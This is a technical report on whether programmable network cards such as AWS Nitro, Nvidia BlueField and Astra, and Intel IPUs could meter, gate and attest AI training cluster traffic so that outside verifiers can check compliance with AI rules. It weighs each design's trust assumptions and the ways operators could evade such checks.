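# DPUs and SmartNICs as trusted enforcement points on AI cluster traffic

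## What the cards do and what a verifier would ask of them

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processor cores, memory and operating system. Like any network card, it plugs into a server and carries the server's traffic, but it can also run software that the server cannot reach. Cloud companies use DPUs to keep their control software away from the customers who rent their machines. DPUs are a type of SmartNIC, a network interface card (NIC) that can be programmed to process traffic itself.

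AI developers train large models on clusters of hundreds or thousands of machines, which exchange data throughout training. Most of the data that leaves a server passes through network cards, so researchers who study how to check compliance with AI rules have taken an interest in the cards. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts network cards and switches, alongside AI chips, among the components that could do the checking. The question is whether a card could count or limit training traffic, prove which machines belong to a cluster, and report both to an outsider who has no particular reason to trust the company running the machines.

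### How a network card became a small computer

A traditional network card has one fixed job. It takes a packet of data that the server's main processor (CPU) has prepared, wraps it in a frame and puts it on the wire. *A Comprehensive Survey on SmartNICs* (Kfoury, Choueiri and colleagues, 2024) describes two later stages. Manufacturers first moved routine chores onto the card, such as computing checksums and tracking connections. Buyers of these "offload" cards could use the built-in functions but not write their own. The next cards had general-purpose cores, which can boot their own copy of Linux, independent of the *host* (the server that contains the card).

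Cloud companies moved infrastructure tasks onto the card in large part to make money. Kfoury and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up to 30% of a data centre's processing capacity, and a company that moves them to the card can rent out the capacity it frees. The move also isolated the infrastructure software from customers, because a customer who takes over the host's operating system has still not reached the software on the card.

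*The NIVIDA BlueField DPU from Acquisition Hodgepodge to Success in AI* (Kennedy, 2025) describes the hardware's fairly haphazard history as a series of acquisitions. Amazon bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and built its Nitro cards on that company's work. Mellanox, which made network cards, bought EZchip, which had already bought Tilera, a maker of many-core processors. Mellanox then connected EZchip's packet processor, built on Arm cores, to its own ConnectX network chip through a switch. Nvidia later bought Mellanox, and the result is the BlueField DPU. Kennedy says Intel's and AMD's cards share the same broad layout.

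The *data plane* is the part of a network that moves packets, and the *control plane* is the software that sets the rules for moving them. On a DPU, the control plane runs on the general-purpose cores, while dedicated circuits move the packets. In the arrangement that Kfoury and colleagues call off-path, an embedded switch follows rules installed in advance to send some packets to the cores and the rest straight to the host. Sending every packet through the cores would allow more elaborate processing, but the cores might not keep up with the link.

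A verifier needs to know whether a card has its own cores and software, and who can change that software. Product names are a poor guide to this. Ajayi and Grant (2025), in *A Chronological Analysis of the Evolution of SmartNICs*, reviewed 370 articles and concluded that the choice between "SmartNIC" and "DPU" is mainly the manufacturer's preference. Intel calls its version an infrastructure processing unit (IPU). Nvidia also sells SuperNICs, which are built for fast traffic between AI chips and have less general computing capacity than a DPU.

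### One packet, from GPU to GPU

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often billions of numbers, a little at a time. After each batch of text, the software computes a *gradient*, which lists how far and in which direction to move each parameter. To speed up training, developers put copies of the model on many GPUs (the chips that do the arithmetic) and give each copy different text, so each computes a different gradient. Before the next update, an operation called *all-reduce* adds up the gradients and gives every copy the same total.

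*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of all-reduce that arranges the GPUs in a ring. With four GPUs, each cuts its gradient into four chunks and passes one chunk to its neighbour, which adds its own numbers and passes the sum along. After three steps, each GPU holds the finished total for one chunk. Three more steps carry the finished chunks round the ring, so that all four GPUs have the complete sum. The number of bytes sent depends largely on the size of the model, so a traffic count might reveal something about training.

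All-reduce is *east-west* traffic, which runs between machines inside the cluster. *North-south* traffic connects the cluster with users, storage and the outside world, and includes loading training data and saving copies of the model. The two usually run over separate networks, and often through different cards. Nvidia, for example, describes cloud companies running their control software on DPUs on the north-south side while SuperNICs carry the east-west traffic. So even if a server has a DPU, its gradients may not pass through it.

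Some traffic between GPUs does not reach a network card because it stays inside a *scale-up domain*. *The Cost of Synchronization in GPU Scale-Up Domains* (2026) defines this as a set of GPUs in one server or rack, joined by a dedicated interconnect, such as Nvidia's NVLink, with roughly ten times the bandwidth of the network outside. The cluster in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) has eight GPUs per domain and one 800-gigabit-class network link for each GPU, so any group of more than eight must use the network. The rack in *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) joins 72 GPUs, so a job that fits inside it can sum all its gradients without sending any through a network card. Developers also deliberately keep the most frequent exchanges, those that split a single layer of the model across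 several GPUs, inside the domain. A card at the server's edge therefore mainly carries gradients exchanged between copies of the model and intermediate results passed between successive stages of a model.

When a GPU has to send a chunk of gradient to a GPU in a server across the hall, a communication library picks the route. The software then adds a work request with the message details to a send queue, and the card takes the requests in order (*RDMACell*, 2026). The card reads the chunk directly from GPU memory over the server's internal PCI Express connection, cuts it into packets, adds headers and sends the packets. Switches forward them to the card at the far end, which strips the headers and writes the data directly into the receiving GPU's memory.

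In *remote direct memory access* (RDMA), one machine's card reads or writes another machine's memory without involving the other machine's CPU. The data bypasses the operating system, so an ordinary packet counter in the host's software would miss it. The card handles every byte, which is the main reason to put a meter there.

RDMA runs mainly over InfiniBand and Ethernet. InfiniBand is a dedicated network with RDMA built in and its own adapters, links and switches. Ethernet is the general-purpose standard, and it carries RDMA through a protocol called RoCE, whose current version puts the data inside ordinary internet packets. Avesani and colleagues note that standard tools can often capture and analyse RoCE traffic, whereas NVLink and PCI Express are hard to inspect without special hardware.

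### How a card proves what it is running

A verifier can put little trust in a count if the party being verified can change the program that produces it. Three pieces of security engineering are relevant to this problem.

A *root of trust* is the part of a device on which all its other checks depend. Software can check other software, but nothing on the device can check what runs first. Designers therefore make the root of trust small and hard to change, usually a little code and one or more keys that the manufacturer fixes in the silicon.

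*Secure boot* starts with the root of trust, which checks the digital signature on the next piece of firmware before the processor runs it and stops if the signature does not match an approved key. Each stage then checks the one after it, so the card runs only code that the holder of the signing key has approved. That code may still have vulnerabilities, and secure boot does not restrict how an administrator later configures the card.

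*Attestation* lets an outsider learn the outcome. In the scheme O'Gara and colleagues set out, the device holds a private key, and the verifier receives the matching public key beforehand. The device takes measurements, such as of the firmware it has loaded, and signs them. The verifier checks the signature and compares the measurements with the values it expects. A valid signature ties the measurements to that particular device, but it does not reveal what is plugged into the device's ports.

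### Metering, gating and membership

*Metering* means recording how many bytes a card sent, to which other cards, and when. The card has to count correctly and deliver the figure to the verifier in a form nobody can alter on the way.

*Gating* means blocking or slowing traffic. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions for AI chips. In a "fixed set", chips connect at high bandwidth only to others in the same pod, with a low-bandwidth link to everything outside. An "adjustable cap" limits how many chips may connect, and only an authorised body such as a regulator can raise it. *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024) explains that in IBM's Vela cluster, a card that receives packets marked for congestion already notifies the sender to slow down. A verifier would want cards to be able to slow traffic for a reason other than congestion, and on someone else's authority.

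*Attesting membership* means proving which machines are in the cluster. This is difficult because a network card gets information only about the devices directly connected to it. Someone has to combine many local statements into a list for the whole cluster, then show that the list is complete.

The other two tasks depend on that list. Accurate meters on 1,000 declared servers reveal little about another 1,000 that the operator never mentioned. Gating has the same weakness. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between clusters that are supposed to be separate.

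*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes *encrypted cluster formation*, which handles gating and membership together. The operator first declares which pairs of devices may communicate, with a unique ID for each. A security processor attached to each AI chip then asks an outside system for permission to send to its list of endpoints, with a limit on bandwidth or time if needed. The outside system returns a certificate and the public keys of those endpoints. A DPU is an attractive substitute for the security processor because some servers already contain one.

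*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 proposed mechanisms by whether they monitor, verify or enforce, and metering, membership and gating match those categories fairly well. The distinction matters in practice because a verifier who only wants a report can tolerate a card that fails occasionally, as long as the failure is visible, while a card that can cut off traffic can also halt a training run by mistake.

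### Five roles, and why the owner is the hard case

Whether a card is trustworthy depends on who is asking and which party they are asking about. The *tenant* rents the server, the *operator* runs it, and the *owner* possesses it. The *vendor* designs the card and signs its firmware. The *verifier* is an outside party that checks whether the owner or operator follows a rule.

One organization can hold several of these roles. Amazon designs its Nitro cards and owns and runs the servers they sit in, so it is vendor, owner and operator, and its customers are the tenants. An AI company that buys servers with BlueField cards and trains its own models on them is owner and operator, Nvidia is the vendor, and there is no tenant.

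Commercial cards are designed to control what tenants can do. In BlueField Astra, a 2026 Nvidia design, a DPU manages the SuperNICs in the same server. According to Nvidia, tenants can move data through the SuperNICs but cannot access the management functions, which remain with the service provider. This suits a cloud company but is awkward for a verifier, because the design gives control to the service provider, the party the verifier has to check.

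An owner can also choose which cards to buy and which links to put them on, change the settings, run a second cable, or take a card to a laboratory and work on it for months. The vendor's signature may stop an owner from replacing the firmware, but that helps the verifier only if the vendor is independent of the owner and the verifier trusts the vendor. Amazon's cards don't meet the first condition, because Amazon is both the vendor and the owner.

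How much this matters depends on how determined the owner is to cheat. O'Gara and colleagues note that for a friendly actor the easiest solution may be ordinary cluster-management software, with no special hardware. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for methods that work even against states determined to hide violations. They consider network taps, which intercept the data exchanged between chips, and propose that both sides vet them.

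*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design meant to work without any processor that both sides must trust. Passive optical splitters on the north-south links let each side observe what the other side's equipment sends. A DPU is the kind of component the design is meant to avoid, because it is a complicated processor, made by one company, that both sides would have to trust without proof. An owner also has reason to worry about a card that an outsider controls and that can read GPU memory, where the model is stored.

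The main reason not to give up at this point is Ansari's argument that the right standard is tamper-evidence, modeled on nuclear inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Interference has to leave traces that an inspector will find, but the hardware need not be unbreakable. That makes the requirements for the card easier to meet and shifts much of the work to whoever inspects the building.

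The evidence on these questions varies in kind and strength. Vendors' design documents show whom a card is meant to keep out, but they are poor evidence that it succeeds. Protocol proposals and calculations can show that a scheme is coherent and what figures to expect from it, usually before anyone has built it. Benchmarks measure whether a card keeps up with its link, normally with nobody trying to cheat. A published attack shows that a particular defence failed under particular conditions, while a lack of published attacks may only mean that few people have tried. Records of deployed clusters can establish whether the cards sit on the links that carry gradients. China's dispute with Nvidia over alleged backdoors is relevant to whether buyers will accept hardware that somebody else can control remotely, which cannot be tested in a laboratory.

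## AWS Nitro: what it protects and from whom

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, launched the Nitro System in 2017. Nitro is a set of cards, chips and software that underlies all the modern servers Amazon rents out through EC2, its computing service. *The Security Design of the AWS Nitro System* (AWS, 2024), a white paper, explains the design. The main outside check is a 2023 review that Amazon commissioned from NCC Group, a British security consultancy.

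In theory, Nitro has much of what a verifier would want in a card that has to resist a tenant. But Amazon is the card's vendor, owner and operator, so the design doesn't protect a verifier from Amazon.

### The parts of a Nitro server

The tenant's software runs on the server's motherboard, and Amazon's runs on one or more Nitro cards. AWS's white paper chapter *The components of the Nitro System* identifies the primary card as the Nitro Controller, which is the root of trust for the whole server and the server's only connection to the services that manage EC2. Other cards with the same basic chip handle the tenant's network traffic, remote disks and local disks. The cards share a case and a power supply with the motherboard and connect to it through PCI Express.

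Everything the tenant sends out of the server must pass through a Nitro card. Recent cards encrypt what they send to other compatible servers, so the card is the last place where Amazon's hardware can read that traffic. A verifier who tapped the cable could count packets but not read their contents. According to AWS, the unencrypted keys exist only in the cards' volatile memory, where neither tenants nor Amazon's staff can read them, so Amazon's administrators couldn't decrypt the traffic either.

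The Nitro Security Chip is on the motherboard and protects the memory that holds the motherboard's firmware, such as the BIOS, which starts the main processors. It also protects the firmware of the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer for remote administration. The Security Chip intercepts every attempt to write to this memory and follows the Controller's instructions on which ones to allow. It also controls the main processors' reset pins, so it can keep them from starting.

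### Booting, and blocking a firmware change

The server starts in this order:

1. The Security Chip holds the main processors and the BMC in reset, so neither can run any code.
2. The Controller runs the permanent code in its own chip, which measures and verifies the next firmware in line.
3. A trusted platform module (TPM), a small chip that stores keys and measurements, helps the Controller detect changes. If there are none, the Controller can decrypt the data it needs to continue. If there are any, the data stays encrypted and Amazon removes the server from service.
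4. The Controller verifies the BIOS, the BMC's firmware and the rest of the motherboard's firmware.
5. The Controller tells the Security Chip to release the main processors and the BMC, which start from the firmware it has just verified.

Suppose a tenant rents a whole server and wants to hide malicious code in the BIOS, where it could attack the next tenant. When the tenant's software sends a write command to the memory that holds the BIOS, the Security Chip intercepts and blocks it. The tenant could try going through the BMC instead, but the Security Chip also sits on the connection between the BMC and the main processors and can act as a firewall there. If a change did get through, the Controller should detect it at the next boot.

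A meter on the card would be similarly out of the tenant's reach. Amazon, however, can replace the card's control firmware while the server is running, and AWS says customers barely notice. This helps Amazon apply security patches, but an inspector who checked the meter's code couldn't assume that the same code was still running the next day.

### With and without a hypervisor

A hypervisor is software that divides one server into several virtual machines, which different tenants can rent. Conventional hypervisors also handle networking and storage, but Amazon moved those jobs to the cards, so the Nitro Hypervisor mainly divides up memory and processor cores and assigns devices such as GPUs to virtual machines. It has no networking software, no general-purpose file system and no shell for typing commands, so an attacker who found a bug in it would have fairly few tools to use.

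Because the cards do much of a hypervisor's usual work, Amazon can also offer servers without one. The tenant directly controls the main processors on these "bare-metal" servers. Meta agreed in 2026 to use Amazon's Graviton processors for AI agents. Zawya's *Meta signs agreement with AWS to power agentic AI on AWS Graviton*, a press release, mentions that bare-metal servers let Meta run its own virtual machines. The Controller can still start, stop and reset such a server through the Security Chip and a private connection to the BMC. A card-based meter could therefore work even if an AI company insisted on running all its own software.

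Getting the meter readings out is harder. In AWS's *Passive communications design*, the hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller, which waits for commands from Amazon's control plane. Neither ever initiates communication, so Amazon can treat any attempt as a sign of a bug or a break-in. Logs also stay on the Controller until the control plane requests them. Unless Amazon let a verifier query the card directly, Amazon's software would collect the readings and pass them on. A signature from the card could show that nobody had altered a reading on the way, but not that Amazon had passed on every reading.

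### The claim that no employee can log in

AWS claims that nobody, including its most privileged administrators, can log in to a Nitro server, read a tenant's memory or read data on encrypted disks. Administrators maintain the servers through a limited set of commands, none of which gives access to customer data. The Nitro cards authenticate and log each command.

Because Amazon's engineers can't log in to production Nitro servers, they can't always investigate a subtle fault on the server where it happened. They sometimes have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate Nitro hardware meant for debugging. Amazon can evidently build Nitro machines that give engineers more access, and it chooses not to put them in production. The claim that no employee can log in is therefore about the servers Amazon currently runs, and it doesn't rule out Amazon as a company creating a way in.

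Amazon also makes a somewhat looser contractual commitment. AWS says that it designs all its systems to prevent staff from accessing customer data "for any unauthorized purposes", but does not specify who authorises them. The stricter technical claim applies to EC2 and certain other services.

### What NCC Group examined

John Redford and Xiang Wen Kuan carried out NCC Group's review in early 2023. Their report, published in German as *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), assesses seven claims. Four are that Amazon staff can't log in to servers or access customer content through administrative commands, on encrypted disks or in encrypted network traffic. The other three are that administrative commands always require authorisation, that Amazon always logs them, and that servers run only tested and signed software.

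NCC Group interviewed senior Nitro engineers, including the lead developer, and used an Amazon system to read internal design documents, without taking copies. It considered what administrators, Nitro developers and the managers who assign permissions could do, and concluded that the design fully supported all seven claims. Liguori quotes the main finding in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*: "As a matter of design, NCC Group found no gaps".

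The phrase "as a matter of design" limits NCC Group's conclusion to the design. NCC Group did no hands-on testing and did not review in detail how Amazon had implemented particular components. Its scope excluded the cards themselves, their firmware and software, the hypervisor and physical security. Redford and Kuan give no assurance that Amazon's information was accurate or that its servers match the design. An engineer who misunderstood the system, or lied about it, could have led the reviewers to the wrong conclusion.

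The review is most useful on the danger from a single dishonest administrator. An administrator needs a short-lived token that works only for specified resources, and quotas limit how many machines one person can affect. Redford and Kuan compare the damage from such misuse to that from a minor hardware failure. They argue that Amazon has a strong commercial incentive to keep its staff away from customer data.

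### What tenants can attest

Amazon also lets tenants prove what software they are running. A Nitro Enclave is an isolated virtual machine that a tenant creates from part of its rented server. It has separate memory and processor cores. Its restrictions include having no persistent storage and no remote login, according to *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026). The Nitro Hypervisor provides a signed document with measurements of the enclave's software. Another service, such as Amazon's key manager, can check the document before releasing a decryption key.

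Amazon's root certificate is at the top of the chain of signatures. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), by Trail of Bits, a security firm independent of Amazon, advises users to get that certificate from a trusted source and to account for AWS as a central point of trust. It also recommends checking the measurements of the whole image, the kernel and the application, and warns that the image's metadata section is not attested.

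NitroTPM, which Amazon introduced in 2022, gives a virtual machine its own TPM. In 2025, Amazon added attestation for ordinary EC2 virtual machines, using disk images whose measurements an outsider can compare with expected values. Tenants can configure such an image to lock out even their own administrators, as AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains.

An AI company could use a Nitro attestation document to show a verifier that a rented machine had started from an agreed image, perhaps one that records training activity. But the measurements in the document describe the tenant's software, so the verifier would have to trust the firmware on Amazon's cards. The document also wouldn't show how many other machines the company was renting.

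### The formally verified component

The biggest recent change is the Nitro Isolation Engine, which Amazon announced in 2025 and released in 2026. This small part of the hypervisor controls all access to virtual machines' memory, processor state and devices. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through it, so Amazon's engineers could concentrate on proving that this part is correct.

AWS used formal verification on the Nitro Isolation Engine, proving mathematically that the program meets its specification for every possible input, whereas tests check only particular cases. Wilson puts the computer-checked proof at 330,000 lines. According to Saidi in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the proof establishes that no unauthorised party can read or alter a virtual machine's private data. It currently covers the operations that start, run and stop a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware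 and the compiler work correctly.

This proof is much stronger evidence than NCC Group's interviews, but it supports a narrower claim. It concerns hypervisor code on the main processor, so it doesn't cover a traffic meter on a Nitro card. It also doesn't apply to bare-metal servers, which have no hypervisor. Amazon released the component for servers with its Graviton5 processor, so that release wouldn't cover, for example, a GPU server with an Intel processor.

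### Nitro in Amazon's AI clusters

Amazon uses Nitro in its GPU servers and in those with Trainium, its own AI chip. These servers exchange data through the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), a fast network interface that runs on Nitro cards, so gradients sent over EFA pass through a card that the tenant can't reprogram. That is better for a verifier than Nvidia's arrangement, in which the DPU may handle only north-south traffic. Exchanges inside a scale-up domain still bypass the cards.

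The number of these machines is growing quickly. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to add 2 million Nvidia GPUs over two years, and that its cloud chief named Nitro's security and EFA as reasons customers choose AWS. Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* reports that seventh-generation Nitro cards each reach up to 1.6 terabits per second, four times the previous generation's maximum. The first server type to use them is network-optimised and has Graviton5 processors, and Amazon has released it only as a preview.

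### When Amazon is the company under inspection

Nitro could be quite useful to a verifier checking an AI company that rents its cluster from Amazon. The AI company is the tenant, and Nitro's design keeps tenants from changing the Nitro cards. Amazon could meter the company's traffic and report the figures to the verifier. The verifier would have to trust Amazon, which might not want to lose a large customer, but wouldn't have to rely on the AI company's own reports.

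Amazon also develops its own models, including Ergo, which runs on Trainium. Nitro offers very little for checking Amazon's own training. Amazon could write firmware that left out part of the traffic, sign it and install it on running servers. Secure boot would accept the firmware because Amazon had signed it, and tenant attestation would look normal because it measures different software. NCC Group's point about incentives doesn't help here, because Amazon's commercial interest in protecting customers gives it no reason to report its own violations.

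Amazon puts some Nitro servers, called Outposts, in customers' buildings. These have an additional hardware key to protect the Controller's encrypted drive. This arrangement separates physical possession from control of the software, as a verifier would want. But Amazon still controls the software, and NCC Group's review excluded physical attacks.

Nitro makes it hard for a few Amazon employees to cheat on their own. Redford and Kuan describe peer review, repeated authorisation checks and continuous monitoring of logs. An executive who wanted a meter that gave false readings would need engineers to write it and others to approve and deploy it, and any of them might refuse or go to a regulator. The executive would also have to deceive outside auditors. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes continuous audits and certifications from several accreditation bodies.

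These controls make cheating harder, probably much harder when the scheme starts with a few engineers. They are weaker against an order from Amazon's leadership, because leadership ultimately decides who reviews changes and what counts as authorised. The Nitro development team also creates and manages the log of administrative access, so an outsider would have to rely on Amazon's own record of what its staff did.

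Saidi says Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the Isolation Engine's source code and proofs. If Amazon did the same for the card firmware, a verifier could see whether the meter's code reports accurately. The verifier would still need evidence from someone other than Amazon that the cards in the data centre were running that code.

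## BlueField, Intel IPU and AMD Pensando: separating the card from the host

Amazon keeps its Nitro cards for servers it runs itself, so a company building its own AI cluster has to buy from another vendor, such as Nvidia (BlueField), Intel (IPU) or AMD (Pensando). The company under inspection usually doesn't write the firmware on these cards, which removes the worst problem with Nitro. But customers expect to configure the cards they buy, and vendors publish manuals explaining how.

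Most of the public evidence on these cards comes from manuals, datasheets, slides and reference designs. The manuals are fairly reliable on what an administrator can change, because customers follow the instructions and would complain if they didn't work.

### BlueField's three modes

Nvidia's *Modes of Operation* describes three modes in which a BlueField-3 card can run. The mode determines whether a meter could run on the card's own cores.

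In *DPU mode*, the card's Arm cores control its network hardware. The first packet of a new flow goes to a virtual switch running on the cores. The switch can then write a rule into the card's hardware so later packets in the flow bypass the cores. When the server starts, the host has no network connection until the virtual switch has loaded its first rules. This makes the card a good place for a meter, but Nvidia calls the mode "host-trusted" because an administrator on the host can still update the card's firmware or change its mode.

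*Zero-trust mode* leaves the Arm cores in control of the card and takes privileges away from the host. The administrator can use separate settings to stop the host from claiming ownership of the network port, reading the hardware counters, tracing the card's activity and writing new firmware. They can also disable RShim, an interface that gives the host access to the card's internals. All management then has to go through the Arm cores or the card's own remote-administration computer (BMC). BlueField cards don't ship in this mode, so an administrator has to turn it on.

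In *NIC mode*, the Arm cores of a BlueField-3 are inactive, and the card works as an ordinary network adapter. Nvidia says this saves power and improves network performance. Switching to this mode would also disable any meter that ran on the cores, but the training job would continue as before.

BlueField-3 SuperNICs, the version for east-west traffic, ship in NIC mode, but Nvidia says they can switch to the other modes. Nvidia's *Supported Platforms and Interoperability* lists them with eight Arm cores, 16 gigabytes of memory and a BMC, about half the cores and memory of a BlueField-3 DPU. A cluster that already has these SuperNICs therefore has a small, idle computer on each link that carries gradients. A cooperative owner could turn these computers on without buying new hardware, though they would use some power and might reduce speed.

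### Who can switch modes

Administrators can change the mode from the host, from the Arm cores, or through either of two baseboard management controllers (BMCs). The card's own BMC accepts commands through Redfish, a standard web interface for managing servers. The server's BMC can also send commands to the card.

| Route | Between DPU mode and NIC mode | Turning zero trust on or off |
|---|---|---|
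| Host's command line or boot menu | Open by default, but an administrator can lock it | Always blocked |
| Command line on the Arm cores | Can enter NIC mode, and nobody can lock this route; can't return, because the cores are then off | Open, and nobody can lock it |
| Boot menu on the Arm cores | Open, and nobody can lock it | Planned |
| Card's BMC, through Redfish | Open, and nobody can lock it | Nvidia's table marks it as unavailable by default, but its instructions include the commands |
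| Server's BMC | Open, and nobody can lock it | Planned |

If an AI company agrees to run a verifier's meter on the Arm cores but leaves the card in ordinary DPU mode, anyone with administrator rights on the host can turn the card into a plain network adapter (NIC mode) by changing one setting and restarting the server. Zero trust mode blocks this, but an administrator logged in to the Arm cores can lift it with one command. Nvidia doesn't support switching directly from zero trust to NIC mode, so the administrator has to restart the system in DPU mode before switching again. None of these steps requires Nvidia's approval.

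These changes leave traces because each needs a reset, for which Nvidia recommends a power cycle. A verifier who expected a signed report from the card every few minutes would notice the gap. But servers also restart for maintenance, so the verifier would have to check the card's mode after every restart, using evidence the administrator couldn't alter.

The manual is inconsistent about Redfish, so a verifier with only the documentation can't tell whether the BMC route is open. An owner can find out by trying the command on a card. The route matters because an operator would use it to change thousands of cards at once.

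### What DOCA Argus observes

DOCA Argus, part of Nvidia's DOCA software framework for BlueField, is a security service that runs on the card. According to Nvidia's deployment guide *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with HBN and Argus DPU Services* (2026), Argus reads selected parts of the host's working memory to determine what the operating system is doing. It reports each new process with its name, ID number and status. If it finds a reverse shell, which gives a remote attacker a command line on the server, it reports the process, the addresses at both ends and the number of bytes transferred.

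Argus also computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each running program and the libraries it has loaded, so it can detect software that differs from the approved version. The host doesn't have to install anything or actively participate.

A verifier could use these hashes to check that a server was running an agreed training program, which counting bytes could not establish. But Argus doesn't measure gradient traffic, because it relies on data the operating system keeps in memory, and RDMA transfers bypass the operating system. An owner who had rewritten the operating system might also be able to mislead Argus, which Nvidia designed to help owners catch intruders.

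The guide's example network has two worker servers, each with one BlueField-3, connected to one high-speed switch. Nvidia treats the host as untrusted and manages the cards over a separate network. The example is good evidence that administrators can install Argus in zero-trust mode, but it doesn't test whether a process can be hidden from Argus.

### Astra brings the east-west cards under the DPU

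In Nvidia's AI servers before Vera Rubin, the 2026 generation, the DPU typically governed only north-south traffic, and software on the host configured the east-west cards. This is a problem on rented bare-metal servers, because a tenant who controls the host may be able to change the settings of the cards that carry gradients.

BlueField Astra (Advanced Secure Trusted Resource Architecture) moves those settings out of the host's reach. In each compute tray, the rack shelf that holds the processors, Nvidia connects a BlueField-4 DPU directly to every ConnectX-9 SuperNIC. If a cloud company wants a tenant's 500 servers to communicate only with one another, its control software sends that policy to the DPU through a management port the tenant can't use. Software on the DPU's Arm cores then programs each SuperNIC over the direct connection, without involving the host's CPU. When a GPU sends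 gradient data, the SuperNIC applies the policy in its own hardware. The DPU can also monitor the SuperNIC over the direct connection.

Gradients do not flow through the DPU's cores. ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA BlueField-4 DPU at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), which covers a presentation by Nvidia, reports that each tray has four 1.6-terabit-per-second links for traffic between GPUs, plus 800 gigabits per second for the DPU. The GPU links total 6.4 terabits per second, eight times what a BlueField-4 can handle. According to ServeTheHome, Astra uses its connections for management, so Nvidia doesn't need a DPU on every SuperNIC's link.

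Nvidia's presenters said that the DPU "owns the data path", and Nvidia wrote in its launch post that the DPU controls all network traffic to and from the tray. These claims are accurate if they mean that the DPU sets the rules, but software on the DPU does not read every packet. The DPU can collect the SuperNICs' counts, but if a SuperNIC counts wrongly, the DPU will pass on the wrong figure. The verifier therefore has to trust the firmware on every SuperNIC in the tray as well as on the DPU.

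Even so, Astra comes closer than any other commercial product to what a verifier would ask for. Nvidia's software for it includes a virtual switch that controls which GPU servers can connect, a service that discovers and sets up devices, and monitoring that the tenant cannot reach. These roughly correspond to gating, membership and metering. Nvidia also promises clearer audit trails, because the policies sit on the DPU rather than the host. However, the cloud company writes those policies, so the trail would record the company's own decisions.

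The BlueField-4 also supports secure boot and attestation, according to Nvidia's June 2026 datasheet. The attestation uses SPDM, a standard that lets a device prove its identity and report signed measurements. A measurement of the firmware alone would be the same whether the policy allowed connections to ten servers or ten thousand. The verifier would also need the policy in the signed report and equivalent evidence from each SuperNIC, but the datasheet lists neither.

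Nvidia has shipped BlueField-4, which it announced in October 2025. CRN Asia's *Nvidia reveals BlueField-4 DPU, packed with 64-Core Grace CPU* reported at the time that the chip would debut in Vera Rubin racks the following year. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* (2026) reported full production in March 2026. By July, CoreWeave, Google Cloud, Microsoft Azure and Oracle had racks running, according to Mitchell's *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants* (2026). CoreWeave, which rents out GPU servers, had made the racks available in its cloud by 1 October, according to Patrizio's *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services* (2026).

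It is unclear which of these companies use Astra. Nvidia says it builds a BlueField into every Vera Rubin system, but its datasheet lists Astra only for "select" Rubin platforms and refers buyers to the software release notes for available features. Large cloud companies may also prefer their own control software. A running rack therefore doesn't prove that the DPU has been given control of the SuperNICs.

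### Intel's IPU

Intel developed its first custom-chip IPU with Google. The chip is the E2000, formerly code-named Mount Evans (Electronic Design, *Google Launches IPU Co-Developed with Intel into Cloud*, 2022). Google introduced it in its C3 virtual machines, which *The next wave of Google Cloud infrastructure innovation* (Mehta, 2022) announced with network speeds of 200 gigabits per second. Google helped design the chip and also owns the servers, so for a verifier checking Google, the card is less independent than one Google had simply bought.

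Intel sells a later version, the E2100, to other customers, who can run their own software on its Arm cores. Intel lists one 200-gigabit model as launched in late 2024, at a recommended price of $3,400. It withdrew a different model in 2025, but its *Product Change Notification* (2025) lists a replacement, so the notice doesn't mean that Intel is discontinuing the product line.

Intel presented the next generation of its IPU, the E2200 or Mount Morgan, at the 2025 Hot Chips conference. *Intel® IPU E2200* (Fleming, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a 400-gigabit card with up to 24 Arm cores and a packet pipeline that customers can program in P4, a language for specifying how hardware handles packets. The pipeline reads a packet's headers, looks them up in tables and edits the packet if necessary. It also contains a meter.

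The E2200's traffic shaper, which holds each packet until an assigned departure time, could be useful for gating. Chips and Cheese's *Intel’s E2200 “Mount Morgan” IPU at Hot Chips 2025* (2025) puts the timing precision at 512 nanoseconds. Software can set the departure times, so the card could slow a particular flow for reasons other than congestion. Intel built the shaper to share bandwidth fairly among cloud customers, but it could also enforce a cap set by a regulator.

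According to Chips and Cheese, the card's RDMA hardware can bypass the packet pipeline to reduce delay. A meter written only in P4 could therefore miss the gradient traffic entirely while accurately counting everything else. Fleming and colleagues list detailed statistics for RDMA flows, so a designer could take the count from those. A verifier would still have to check which part of the card produced the figure.

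Intel's slides show an "airgap" between the host's applications and the infrastructure software on the card. This is a separation of software and privileges, which a flaw in the card could breach. It is not an airgap in the usual sense of two systems with no connection, because an IPU plugs into the host through PCI Express. A dedicated management processor handles secure boot.

The E2200 can also act as a PCI Express switch connecting the GPUs to the host, a more unusual arrangement that Intel calls converged mode. Traffic the GPUs sent to the network by this route would have to enter the card. One IPU can instead serve as the network card for up to four hosts, which would leave a verifier with fewer devices to check. However, Intel promotes the E2200 for front-end AI networks, which carry north-south traffic, so buyers may have little reason to put it between GPUs.

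Intel's plans for later generations are vague. Its 2022 roadmap, which ran to 2026, included 800-gigabit products as well as Mount Morgan. In April 2026, Intel and Google said they were expanding their joint development of custom IPUs, but didn't name a generation or a release date.

### AMD's two Pensando lines

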